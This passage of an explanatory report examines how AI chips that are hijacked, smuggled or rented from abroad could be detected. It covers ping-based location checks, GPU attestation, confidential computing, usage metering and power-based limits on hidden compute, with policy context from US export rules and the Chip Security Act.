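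Licensing also gives intruders a new way to stop legitimate work. Petrie's security goals for the blocks include preventing this, but some attacks don't involve the blocks' own circuits. An intruder on the host could discard licences as they arrived, or restart the server repeatedly so that its chips kept losing their allowance. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the issuer's signing keys would disable the chips permanently, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

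Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that if the chips lose contact with the issuer, there is time to restore it or even to deliver new licences on a storage device. But an intruder can keep using the chips for those days after the issuer has decided to cut them off.

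## Verifying where a chip is

A smuggled chip keeps working in another country until its licence expires, which can take days. Location verification could expose the smuggling sooner by checking that the chip is still at the location listed in its paperwork, but a hijacked chip passes this check because it hasn't moved.

### How a ping limits distance

The leading method is ping-based location verification, which some authors call delay-based verification. It uses landmarks, which are trusted servers in known places. One check works like this:

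1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge containing a new random number, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature against the chip's public key.
4. The verifier converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The random number prevents anyone from preparing replies in advance. The signature shows that the right chip replied, as long as its key hasn't leaked.

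The signal covers the distance twice. If t is the round-trip time and v is the signal's speed, the distance d must satisfy:

d ≤ v × t ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time means at most 100 km of distance. A reply after 3 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 km. It is probably closer, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a verifier who suspected a radio link would have to allow 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time instead of 100.

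Several landmarks can narrow the area. If two landmarks are 500 km apart and each gets a reply in 3 milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 km of both, in a lens-shaped area 100 km wide and about 330 km long. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best.

That is precise enough to catch most smuggling between countries. For example, a smuggler might move a chip from Singapore to the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 km away, and leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer challenges in its place. The computer doesn't have the chip's key, so it must forward each challenge to Hainan, and the round trip takes about 20 milliseconds by fibre. A commentary in the Washington Examiner explains that an attacker can add delay but can't remove it.

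Satellite positioning is more precise but easier to fool. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that attackers can fake GPS signals, and that real signals often don't get through data centre walls.

### The CSET study

*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, compared ways of locating chips. Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author, about the findings.

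The study covers inspections in person, by mail and by video, as well as inventory software and three kinds of geolocation: GPS, pings, and inferring a chip's position from the networks it connects to. It judges each method on whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings meet all four criteria. The other methods fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warns of one security risk with video inspections, which is that an owner could stage them or fake the footage with AI.

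Feldgoise and his colleagues then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what inspections and pings would cost and how many diverted chips each would find. Inspections didn't find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. Nobody knows how many chips smugglers move, but this result held across the range of figures simulated. Feldgoise says pings have "serious limitations", though, and he and his colleagues recommend supplementing them with inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results.

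The study measures success by the number of diverted chips found. A hijacked chip isn't diverted, so a method could do very well in the simulation and still find no hijackings.

### Why a hijacked chip passes

Suppose the 64 chips in the example are in Singapore, and a landmark across the city gets their replies in 1 millisecond. An intruder 8,000 km away logs in and starts a job. The intruder's messages take at least 80 milliseconds for the round trip by fibre, but the landmark times only its own exchange with each chip, so it still gets a correctly signed reply in 1 millisecond. If the landmark checked every chip once a day, it would record 640 passes over the 10 days in which the intruder took 3,840 chip-hours.

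The intruder's level of access does not change this result. An account-level intruder has no effect on the chip's replies. A host-level intruder may be able to delay or discard them, but that would make the chip look distant or missing and draw attention to it. An administrator-level intruder could change the address in the owner's records, but has no reason to, because the true address already passes the check.

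A saboteur who controlled the hosts could delay the replies, making lawfully held chips look smuggled and putting their owner under investigation. A location alarm can therefore be a sign of an intrusion, though not specifically of stolen computing time.

The owner could instead time the intruder's connection. An 80-millisecond delay would look odd if the account belonged to someone who works in the same building. But the intruder could rent a server in Singapore and log in through it, and the owner would then measure the distance to that server. The smuggler's relay fails because only the chip has the key, whereas a stolen password works from any computer.

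### Chips rented from abroad

Location checks also can't reveal who is using a chip that its owner has rented out. A company in one country can rent chips in another and use them over the internet. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore. A ping would give the same result whether the GPU was running cloud services for an American company or belonged to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

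American regulators treat such rentals as an existing business. Their remote-access rule of 19 November 2026 covers data centres that were already providing significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports that these data centres have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue, and otherwise may "face future export restrictions". The firm calls the government's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements "contestable", so some owners may have believed they were renting out chips lawfully while the government thought otherwise.

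The rule's threshold is equivalent to more than 570 H200-class chips, if each has the highest performance the January rule allows. The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work among linked sites. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips arrive.

To enforce this, regulators need to know who the customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres and exporters to investigate their customers, including indirect ownership by companies or people in the restricted countries. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. The customer's ownership and the purpose of the work don't affect how long a chip takes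 to answer a ping, so regulators can't check either by timing pings.

| | Smuggled chip | Chip rented from abroad | Hijacked chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the chip in its declared place? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did the lawful owner agree to the use? | Not necessarily | Yes | No |
| Does the owner have a contract with the user? | Not necessarily | Yes | No |
| Likely result of a location check | Fail | Pass | Pass |

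A rental leaves a contract and payments, which a regulator can demand to see. A hijacking leaves neither.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the main US proposal for compulsory location checks. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted by Rehman, would give the Secretary of Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone had "illegally diverted" a chip to a destination of concern.

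The Act allows the mechanism to be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including pings and periodic on-site audits. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, which could give a dishonest owner time to move evidence before the inspectors arrive. But even a surprise audit of the chips' location wouldn't reveal the hijacking in the 64-chip example, so the owner could comply fully with the Act throughout.

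The Act also would not require a way to switch off a chip remotely. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause that rules out requiring a "kill switch" or geofencing (restricting a chip's operation to a permitted area).

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the Act and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports China's objections. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills, so Scott's approval was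 the last one needed. As of 4 December the leaders had not released the text of the defence package, and the Act was not yet law.

The AI Overwatch Act, another of the three bills, contains language on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres. Like the November rule, it addresses the companies using the chips remotely rather than the chips' location, which the Chip Security Act addresses.

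### The dispute over feasibility

Supporters say that chip makers could introduce pings quickly and cheaply. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* finds a software-only version feasible in the near future. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. The article cites IAPS estimates that a firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The H100 demonstration instead used existing Google cloud servers, which might cost less.

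Chip companies have been more doubtful in public. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip makers, joined other trade groups in asking Congress to conduct a full technical review before passing any requirement. In March 2026 the association called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an *MIT Technology Review* report in which Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him they could meet the requirements: "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

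Nvidia's recent actions are better evidence than Foster's recollection. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia presented the requirement as a way to combat smuggling. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and assesses their location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will begin.

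Timing a chip's replies is probably feasible, since the chip's maker is requiring customers to install software that does something similar. However, a tool that works for cooperative customers may not withstand a smuggler trying to defeat it. Some of the industry's objections also aren't technical. For example, Nvidia has warned that foreign buyers may not trust chips they suspect of containing backdoors. IAPS also acknowledges that pings reveal little before chips are connected, such as while they are in transit or in a warehouse.

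These difficulties matter less to the owner of hijacked chips, but installing Fleet Intelligence would give that owner dependable evidence only that the chips were in the right place. Its other function, monitoring how the chips perform, might be more useful.

### Ruling out theft

A location check can still help once something else has raised suspicion. Suppose the owner in the example receives signed reports that the chips were busy 85% of the time, but the job records account for only 60%. Someone might have stolen some chips and be running them elsewhere, an intruder might be using them where they are, or the job records might be incomplete.

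If every chip responds promptly to a nearby landmark, the owner can largely rule out theft. If investigators initially put the probability of theft at 20%, hijacking at 50% and incomplete records at 30%, ruling out theft raises the probability of hijacking to 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5%, and that of incomplete records to 37.5%. The location check doesn't help them choose between these two explanations, but it lets them concentrate on accounts, host computers and job records instead of searching for missing hardware.

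Pings locate a chip to within 32 km at best, so they can't show whether a chip is still in its rack or a thief has reconnected it across town. An owner with one small cluster could learn more by checking the serial numbers in the racks. Pings are more useful to an owner with chips at several distant sites, or to a foreign regulator who can't visit quickly. Regular pings also create a record of when each chip responded. If a chip stopped responding for two days and then returned, someone may have removed it and had time to tamper with it. An unbroken series of prompt replies makes a long absence unlikely.

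## Attesting the chip and its software

A chip that disappears for two days and comes back with altered software could still pass a location check, because it would have kept its private key. Remote attestation checks the software by comparing the chip's signed report with a list of approved values. This can expose tampering, but most hijackers don't need to tamper with the chip.

### How a GPU reports on itself

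Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already support attestation, although the company publishes few details. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, pieced together how it works on the H100 from source code, patents and their own experiments:

1. During manufacture, each GPU receives a unique secret key in tiny fuses that nobody can reset. Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key.
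2. When the GPU starts, it runs a small permanent program that checks the signature on the next piece of firmware before running it. That piece checks the one after it, and so on. This process is called secure boot.
3. The GPU measures what it loads by calculating hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. The GPU combines firmware measurements with its secret key to make another key, which it uses to sign reports.
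4. The verifier sends a fresh random number, as in a location check.
5. The GPU returns a signed report containing 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings.
6. The verifier checks the signature and asks Nvidia's servers whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. It then downloads Nvidia's reference values for that version of the software and compares them with the hashes in the report.

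Secure boot alone would stop a GPU from running firmware that Nvidia never signed, but not from running an old version with a known security flaw, because that version still has a valid signature. Attestation lets the verifier see which version is running and reject a flawed one.

### What the report leaves out

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results that a verifier gets from one check. The main ones are:

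- the GPU's model and unique ID
- the versions of its driver and start-up firmware
- whether secure boot and debugging features are on
- whether the report contains the right random number
- whether the hashes match the reference values
- whether the certificates are valid, expired or revoked

The list has no field for the user, the job, the job's purpose or the program that the GPU is running. These results can show that the chip is genuine and that its own firmware is approved, but not that anyone authorised the job.

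The check for a single GPU is the same for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the later Blackwell generation, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*. Nvidia's *Quick Start Guide* covers a more complicated case, a server with eight GPUs and four switches that connect them, all assigned to one customer. Each GPU and switch has its own report, so the verifier also has to establish that they are all in the same server. Otherwise, a server with altered firmware could forward the challenge to an unaltered server and return that server's answer.

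Nvidia's *nvSwitch Claims* includes an optional list of the GPUs connected to each switch, and a GPU's attestation results can list the switches it is connected to, so the verifier can compare the two lists.

The problem grows with the size of the system. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which the company says is in full production, has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* says the company's security features now extend across the whole rack. But in a June 2026 conference talk, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson still listed tying separate components into one trusted system among the industry's open problems.

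### What an intrusion would change

Suppose the owner in the 64-chip example attests every GPU once an hour. Over the 10 days, the verifier receives 15,360 reports. About 3,840 of them come from GPUs running the intruder's job at the time, and they look no different from the rest.

An intruder who has only a stolen account runs jobs on the genuine chip with the owner's driver and firmware, so nothing that the GPU measures changes.

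An intruder who controls the host has little reason to install altered firmware on the GPU, because the genuine firmware will run a hijacked job. If the intruder tried anyway, secure boot should reject the altered firmware, and if it still loaded, its hash should not match the expected value.

Changing the host's own software is more useful to a hijacker, for example to hide a process or falsify the GPU readings that staff see. The GPU's report can miss these changes. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user describes modifying Nvidia's kernel driver, the part that runs in the operating system, and being surprised that attestation still passed. Another poster explained that the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but that "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly".

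The owner also needs measurements from the host's ordinary processor to catch a modified driver. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks Nvidia GPUs together with the virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a physical one) that uses them. This combined check could reveal an altered driver inside the virtual machine, but not necessarily changes to the host underneath, which the owner would have to measure separately.

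A host-level intruder can also prevent a report from reaching the verifier. Nvidia's *Getting Started* explains that the program that collects reports from a Blackwell GPU needs root access (full administrator rights). An intruder with the same access could stop the program. A missing report would itself be a warning, but a server that is down for repairs also sends no reports.

An intruder who controls the owner's management systems can change how the owner handles attestation reports without altering the reports themselves. They could add a modified driver to the list of approved software or switch off the alarm for failed checks. An outside verification service makes the results harder to falsify, but the owner still decides which software to approve, and the intruder can make that decision in the owner's name.

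### Loaded software and running software

A measurement describes software as it was when it loaded. For the GPU's firmware, this is nearly as good as a continuous check. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the hardware prevents changes to the firmware until the next reset.

Ordinary programs lack this protection. If an intruder uses a bug to take over an approved program while it is running, the program's file and its recorded hash stay the same. The computer's memory now contains the intruder's instructions, but nobody has measured them.

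Many AI systems can run an intruder's code without any such takeover, because they are built to run code that users submit. In the Ray hijackings, the owners had installed Ray themselves, so a measurement taken when it started would have matched the genuine program. The attackers submitted their mining software later, as jobs. Attestation would probably have missed ROME's mining for the same reason.

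Nvidia's *GPU Claims* includes a comparison of "runtime measurements" with reference values. "Runtime measurements" appears to refer to the state of the GPU's firmware and settings when the verifier asks for a report, not to the job the GPU is running.

More frequent checks guard against a dishonest owner who loads approved firmware for an inspection and then replaces it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests several ways to prevent this, including challenges at random times and a counter in the chip that advances whenever the chip runs without properly signed firmware. These could show that approved firmware was present throughout the 10 days, but they would not have revealed the hijacking, because the approved firmware would have stayed in place during it.

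### Confidential computing

Nvidia developed its GPU attestation largely to support confidential computing, which shields a job from whoever operates the server. For example, a hospital might want to analyse patient records on rented GPUs without letting the cloud provider read them. It would work roughly like this:

1. The hospital's program runs in a confidential virtual machine. The server's processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the host's operating system doesn't have.
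2. The GPU reserves most of its memory as a protected area and blocks the host from reading it.
3. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on encryption keys for the data they exchange.
4. The hospital attests both, and sends the patient records only if the results are satisfactory.

Here the owner of the chips is a potential attacker. Red Hat (2026) says one of the GPU's start-up checks ensures that the firmware "has not been tampered with by the device owner".

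Confidential computing also protects honest customers from some hijackers. An intruder who controlled the host shouldn't be able to read the hospital's records or secretly alter its results, but could still run jobs on idle GPUs.

Confidential computing can also protect a thief's job from the chip's owner. If a provider offers confidential virtual machines, an intruder with a stolen account may be able to start one like any other customer. An intruder who controls the host could set one up on a server with suitable processors because, as Gu and colleagues note, that control lets them change the GPU's confidential-computing settings.

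Gu and colleagues wrote a program that tried to read every control register on an H100 from the host, to measure how much confidential mode blocks. Registers are small storage locations that hold settings and status information. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of about 4.2 million reads returned a value. In confidential mode, only 0.02% did, and nearly all the rest returned zero.

| What the owner might examine | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
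|---|---|---|
| The job's code and data in memory | Readable | Encrypted or blocked |
| Control registers, H100 | 7.94% return a value | 0.02% return a value |
| GPU performance counters | Available | Off |
| GPU readings from the server's management controller | Detailed | Basic health only |
| Electricity use | Visible | Visible |
| Network destinations | Visible | Visible |

Attaching a device to monitor the GPUs' connections may not help either. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, traffic between the eight GPUs in a Hopper server is unencrypted, but Blackwell encrypts it.

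The owner still has some evidence. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that confidential mode did not increase energy use in tests and sometimes reduced it slightly. The owner would therefore still see a busier, hotter server during a stolen training run. The host can also see that a virtual machine exists and which GPUs it has.

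Gu and colleagues found that some information about commands to the GPU remains unencrypted, and that the timing of large data transfers might reveal their size. They want Nvidia to fix these leaks, but the leaks could also help the victim of a hijacking detect it.

Confidential mode may be the most useful clue of hijacking. A GPU's attestation report includes its security settings, and switching modes requires a reset. An owner who never uses confidential mode could set an alarm for any GPU that enters it. That alarm would be useless to a cloud provider with hundreds of customers who use the mode.

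The owner can always stop a hidden job, because Nvidia's design doesn't try to prevent the operator from cutting off a server's power or network. But shutting down the virtual machine or resetting the GPU destroys the encryption keys, so the owner may never learn what the job was doing.

### Admitting only approved programs

The owner could use attestation as an entry check, letting a job use a GPU only if the job's virtual machine is on an approved list. In confidential mode, Nvidia's GPUs already have a gate that might serve this purpose. According to Nvidia's guide to its attestation software, a GPU can't run workloads until someone marks it "Ready", which does not happen automatically after a successful check. The owner could have a separate server do this after checking the hashes of the virtual machine and the GPU's firmware against the list.

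Attestation could work well for a company that runs the same chatbot on all its GPUs for weeks at a time. The owner would approve one virtual machine, and a different one containing a cryptocurrency miner or an unfamiliar model would not match it. An intruder would have to misuse the chatbot itself.

A research cluster is much harder to protect because its users keep changing their code. If 20 researchers each changed a program 10 times a day, the owner would have to approve 2,000 versions in 10 days. The owner could more practically approve one virtual machine containing PyTorch and let researchers run whatever they like inside it, but an intruder with a researcher's password could do the same.

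An intruder who uses a stolen account to run the owner's training software can get past even a strict list of approved software. Using a different dataset would reveal the intruder only if the owner measured datasets too. To stop this intruder, the gate would also have to check proof of the user's permission.

A host-level intruder might be able to open the gate or bypass it. The command that marks a GPU "Ready" requires root access, which this intruder may already have. The gate also applies only in confidential mode, so the intruder could try switching the GPU back to ordinary mode. An owner who required confidential mode everywhere would see the change at the next attestation if the check ran on a system the intruder didn't control.

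An intruder with administrator access could add a program to the approved list. The owner could guard against this by requiring two people to sign each addition with keys stored outside the management system. This is slower, but it would add little work if the list rarely changes.

Confidential mode also reduces performance. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, ran the same workloads on one server with the mode on and off. With well-chosen settings, it slowed inference by about 1–3%, but common software with poor settings lost 30–40% of its speed. Training on eight GPUs was about 10–13% slower, mainly because the GPUs had to encrypt the data they sent one another.

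At that rate, the 9,216 chip-hours of authorised work in the example would take roughly 900 to 1,400 more chip-hours if it were all training. That is less than the 3,840 chip-hours the intruder stole, but the owner would lose that time every 10 days, even without an intruder.

### Weaknesses in the hardware

All of this assumes that the chip's security features work. Baker and colleagues doubt that the features in current and next-generation AI chips are robust enough for rival states to rely on when checking each other's compliance with an agreement.

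They describe a mixed record on hardware security. Researchers with small budgets have defeated security features from leading companies, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and related hardware security. Some products, including iPhones, have become considerably more secure. But chip makers rarely invite leading outside experts to attack their designs, and customers usually care more about speed than security.

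Other difficulties are harder to avoid. A verifier may not trust the companies that designed and made the chip, or the people who have it in their building. Hardware flaws are usually permanent, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They think these problems may be solvable with a major effort, and acknowledge that existing features might prove secure enough.

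Physical attacks matter less to a hijacking victim than to a suspicious government, because the intruder is working remotely. A flaw exploitable through software would still matter, because an intruder on the host might use it to make an altered GPU produce a clean report. Nvidia could fix some such flaws with a firmware update, but not one in the permanent code that starts secure boot.

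## Logging how much a chip is used

A GPU can pass every attestation check while running an unauthorized user's job, because the attestation report doesn't cover how long the GPU worked. Compute accounting measures this operating time and compares it with the work the owner can explain. If much of the time is unexplained, hijacking is one possible reason.

Baker and colleagues discuss compute accounting for treaties covering thousands of chips, but the arithmetic also works for a small cluster.

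*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version that compares declared work with the chips' total capacity. In the 64-chip example, the staff used 9,216 of the 15,360 available chip-hours, leaving 6,144. The owner can't tell from that figure whether the chips were idle or working for someone else during those hours. A meter would show that they were idle for 2,304 chip-hours and busy for the other 3,840.

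### A counter that only goes up

The counters already in AI chips mainly help programmers find faults and improve performance. O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset these counters, so an intruder who controls the host might be able to erase the evidence of an unauthorized job. They propose secure meters that users can't reset, together with monotonic counters, whose totals can only rise and are kept when the power is off.

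Saving the total is difficult because flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, is too slow to update after every operation and wears out with frequent use. The chip could save its total once an hour instead, but an intruder could then restart the server every 59 minutes to erase the usage counted since the last save. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a capacitor that holds enough charge to save the total when the power fails.

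Intel's discontinued On Demand scheme had some of these features. Intel's documentation describes separate counters for licensed features as well as the uptime counter. The processor could sign a hash of the memory holding the meter record, so a verifier could check that nobody had altered a copy. The Linux kernel's documentation (2022) lists the meter record as read-only, so ordinary software on the host could read the totals but not change them through the kernel's interface.

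No AI chip has a usage meter designed to resist tampering by the chip's own user. Ansari compares three ways to build one: spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, adding a separate guarantee processor, or adapting the existing counters. Adapting the counters is the cheapest but the weakest against an attacker, because firmware can access them. Ansari would use adapted counters where chip operators cooperate, and guarantee processors where the stakes are higher. He cites an estimate that full on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

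Owners can roughly measure a chip's use from its existing counters. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) combines a GPU's clock speed with a counter for its tensor cores, the circuits that multiply grids of numbers, to estimate how much floating-point work the GPU is doing. This requires no change to the jobs, so the estimate would include an unauthorized training run. Like other floating-point counts, it would miss most cryptocurrency mining. An intruder with host-level access might also falsify the readings before they reached the owner.

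Cloud customers have another option, because providers already record chip-hours for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable now.

### A log that nobody can quietly edit

A trustworthy meter is little use if an intruder can change its readings afterwards. One solution is for the chip to sign a log entry every hour containing:

- the chip's ID and the time
- the entry's number in the sequence
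- the running total of busy hours
- a hash of the previous entry

The owner keeps copies of the log on a separate system. If an intruder changes an entry, its signature no longer matches. Deleting an entry leaves a gap in the numbering, and the next entry still contains the deleted entry's hash.

The running total also limits the damage from missing entries. If a chip's total is 1,000 busy hours at the start of the 10 days and 1,204 at the end, the owner can tell that it was busy for 204 hours, even if every entry in between is missing. An intruder on the host would have to block all later entries to hide the work, and the owner should notice when a chip stops reporting.

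A similar log could cover network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that a verifier should hash and timestamp everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator could later be required to show that the declared work matches those hashes.

### Subtracting authorised use

The basic test is:

unexplained use = metered use − authorised use

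The owner investigates if the result exceeds a tolerance. In the example, the meters record 13,056 chip-hours and the staff's authorised jobs account for 9,216, which leaves 3,840 unexplained.

The owner has to tolerate some discrepancy because engineers run hardware tests without logging them, and the scheduler and the chip may record different end times for a job. If the limit is 5% of capacity, or 768 chip-hours, the stolen work is five times the limit. But, as with a licence allowance, an intruder who knew the limit could stay just below it, in this case by using the equivalent of about three chips running continuously.

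An excess shows that someone ran work missing from the records, but not who ran it. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence by asking for clarification, then investigating more closely if necessary. The owner could first ask the engineers about unlogged tests, then examine the servers with the largest excess.

Counting operations can cause false alarms, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a declared training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for which the chips actually performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. This innocent excess of 50% is larger than the 42% that the intruder in the example adds to the staff's work. Counting chip-hours avoids this problem, because a job's recorded running time already includes the repeated calculations.

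Chip-hours have a different weakness, because a scheduler usually records how long a job reserved a chip, not how long the chip was busy. In the university cluster whose energy use Lei and colleagues measured, programs were loaded but nearly inactive for 19.7% of their running time. If the same were true of the staff's jobs here, about 1,816 of their 9,216 reserved chip-hours would be idle. The meters would then record 11,240 busy chip-hours with the intruder, and the unexplained use would fall to 2,024 chip-hours, although the intruder's use had not changed.

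Comparing each hour separately would reveal the rest. The intruder in the example works only when the staff have no jobs running, so a chip that is busy during an unreserved hour is suspicious whatever the total. A host-level intruder could respond by working only during lulls in the staff's jobs, but this would be slower and more likely to disrupt those jobs.

### The same theft in the job records

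How much of the theft this subtraction reveals depends on whether the intruder can get the stolen hours into the records of authorised use.

| Intruder | Metered chip-hours | Authorised, according to the job records | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-level, bypassing the scheduler | 13,056 | 9,216 | 3,840 |
| Account-level | 13,056 | 13,056 | 0 |
| Administrator-level, with altered records | 13,056 | Up to 13,056 | As little as 0 |

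Compute accounting works best against the host-level intruder, because the chip still counts work that the intruder has hidden from the scheduler and the operating system.

An intruder who hijacks an account has far less access, but their jobs count as authorised, so the chip's logged use does not exceed its authorised use. Even a perfect meter would not detect the theft, because the error is in the figure for authorised use.

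Breaking the total down by user might help. If 20 researchers shared the staff's work equally, each would use about 461 chip-hours. An intruder who ran all the stolen work through one account would raise that account's total to about 4,301 chip-hours. That would stand out, unless the researcher was known for large training runs or the intruder had stolen several passwords.

An intruder with administrator access can add false jobs or lengthen real ones until the job records match the usage meters. Sending the records to an outside system every hour would expose later changes, but not a false job that the intruder entered before running it.

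### Checking without the job records

A verifier who doesn't trust the job records could estimate how long the declared work should have taken. One method that Baker and colleagues describe is:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation here is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a job achieves. It can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, so the verifier has to choose a figure. If the verifier chooses a low figure, a dishonest owner could claim that an efficient job took more hours than it did and use the spare hours for hidden work.

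Overestimating how efficiently jobs use the chips causes false alarms. If the staff's jobs ran at 40% of peak speed but the verifier assumed 50%, the declared work would account for only 7,373 of the staff's 9,216 hours. The remaining 1,843 hours would look suspicious even if nobody had broken in. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what similar jobs achieve in practice and helping inefficient operators improve.

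A verifier could also test whether a chip is busy by giving it a task and timing it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes puzzles that take a predictable time on an unoccupied GPU, and a memory test that slows down if the required data isn't in the GPU's own memory. It lists detecting "covert GPU sharing" as one possible use.

In the example, the intruder uses 3,840 of the 6,144 chip-hours when the staff have nothing running. A puzzle sent at a random moment in that time would have a 62.5% chance of reaching a busy chip, and three independent puzzles would have about a 95% chance of catching the intruder at least once. However, an intruder on the host might see a puzzle arrive and pause the stolen job. A test that needed most of the GPU's memory would be harder to evade, because the intruder would also have to move the job's data out of that memory. An account-level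 intruder would again escape detection, because the verifier would expect the chip to be busy.

### How much work a power meter can miss

Power meters can also check how much a chip is used, without relying on the host's software, and technicians can add them to existing servers. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work such a meter could miss. They consider a dishonest operator who controls the whole machine, declares some of its work and hides the rest. They assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work took place.

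They model a chip's power use as:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

Overhead is the power that doesn't go into calculation, such as leakage, idle power and cooling. Energy per operation varies, so the meter can give the same reading for a chip doing a few energy-intensive operations as for one doing many that each use little energy.

On Nvidia A100 GPUs, the format of the numbers had the largest effect on energy per operation, changing it by a factor of 13.5. The values themselves changed it by a factor of 1.88, since multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors than multiplying varied numbers. Where the data was stored made only a 4% difference. Kimpson and colleagues couldn't control the chip's clock, which is linked to its voltage, so they estimated from device physics that voltage changes the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5.

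Two limits constrain the cheater. One is the energy budget. The verifier has no grounds for an alarm if an honest run of the declared work could have used as much energy as the meter recorded. A cheater can therefore run the declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the savings on hidden work:

hidden operations ≤ (D × (r<sub>high</sub> − r<sub>low</sub>) + ΔE) ÷ c

D is the number of declared operations, and r<sub>high</sub> and r<sub>low</sub> are the most and least energy that each of them might use. ΔE is the uncertainty in the overhead energy, and c is the least energy that a hidden operation can use.

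The other limit is capacity. If the declared work uses a share h of the chip's capacity, only 1 − h is left for hidden work. But the hidden work may use a faster number format. An A100's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit integers as with the 16-bit floating-point numbers common in AI training, so the limit becomes 2 × (1 − h).

Beta (β) is the smaller of the two limits, expressed as a share of the work the chip could do in the declared format. It is the largest hidden computation that the power readings can't rule out.

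Kimpson and colleagues then measured the quantities in the formula. With 16-bit numbers, a declared operation cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). To find the cost of hidden work, they ran a fixed declared job in a 10-second window, added varying amounts of 8-bit work and recorded the extra energy. The lowest plausible cost was 0.51 picojoules. Overhead varied by up to 41.2 watts, depending mainly on whether the chip was cold or had just finished heavy work. At the A100's peak of 312 trillion operations a second, these figures give:

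energy limit = 2.14h + 0.26

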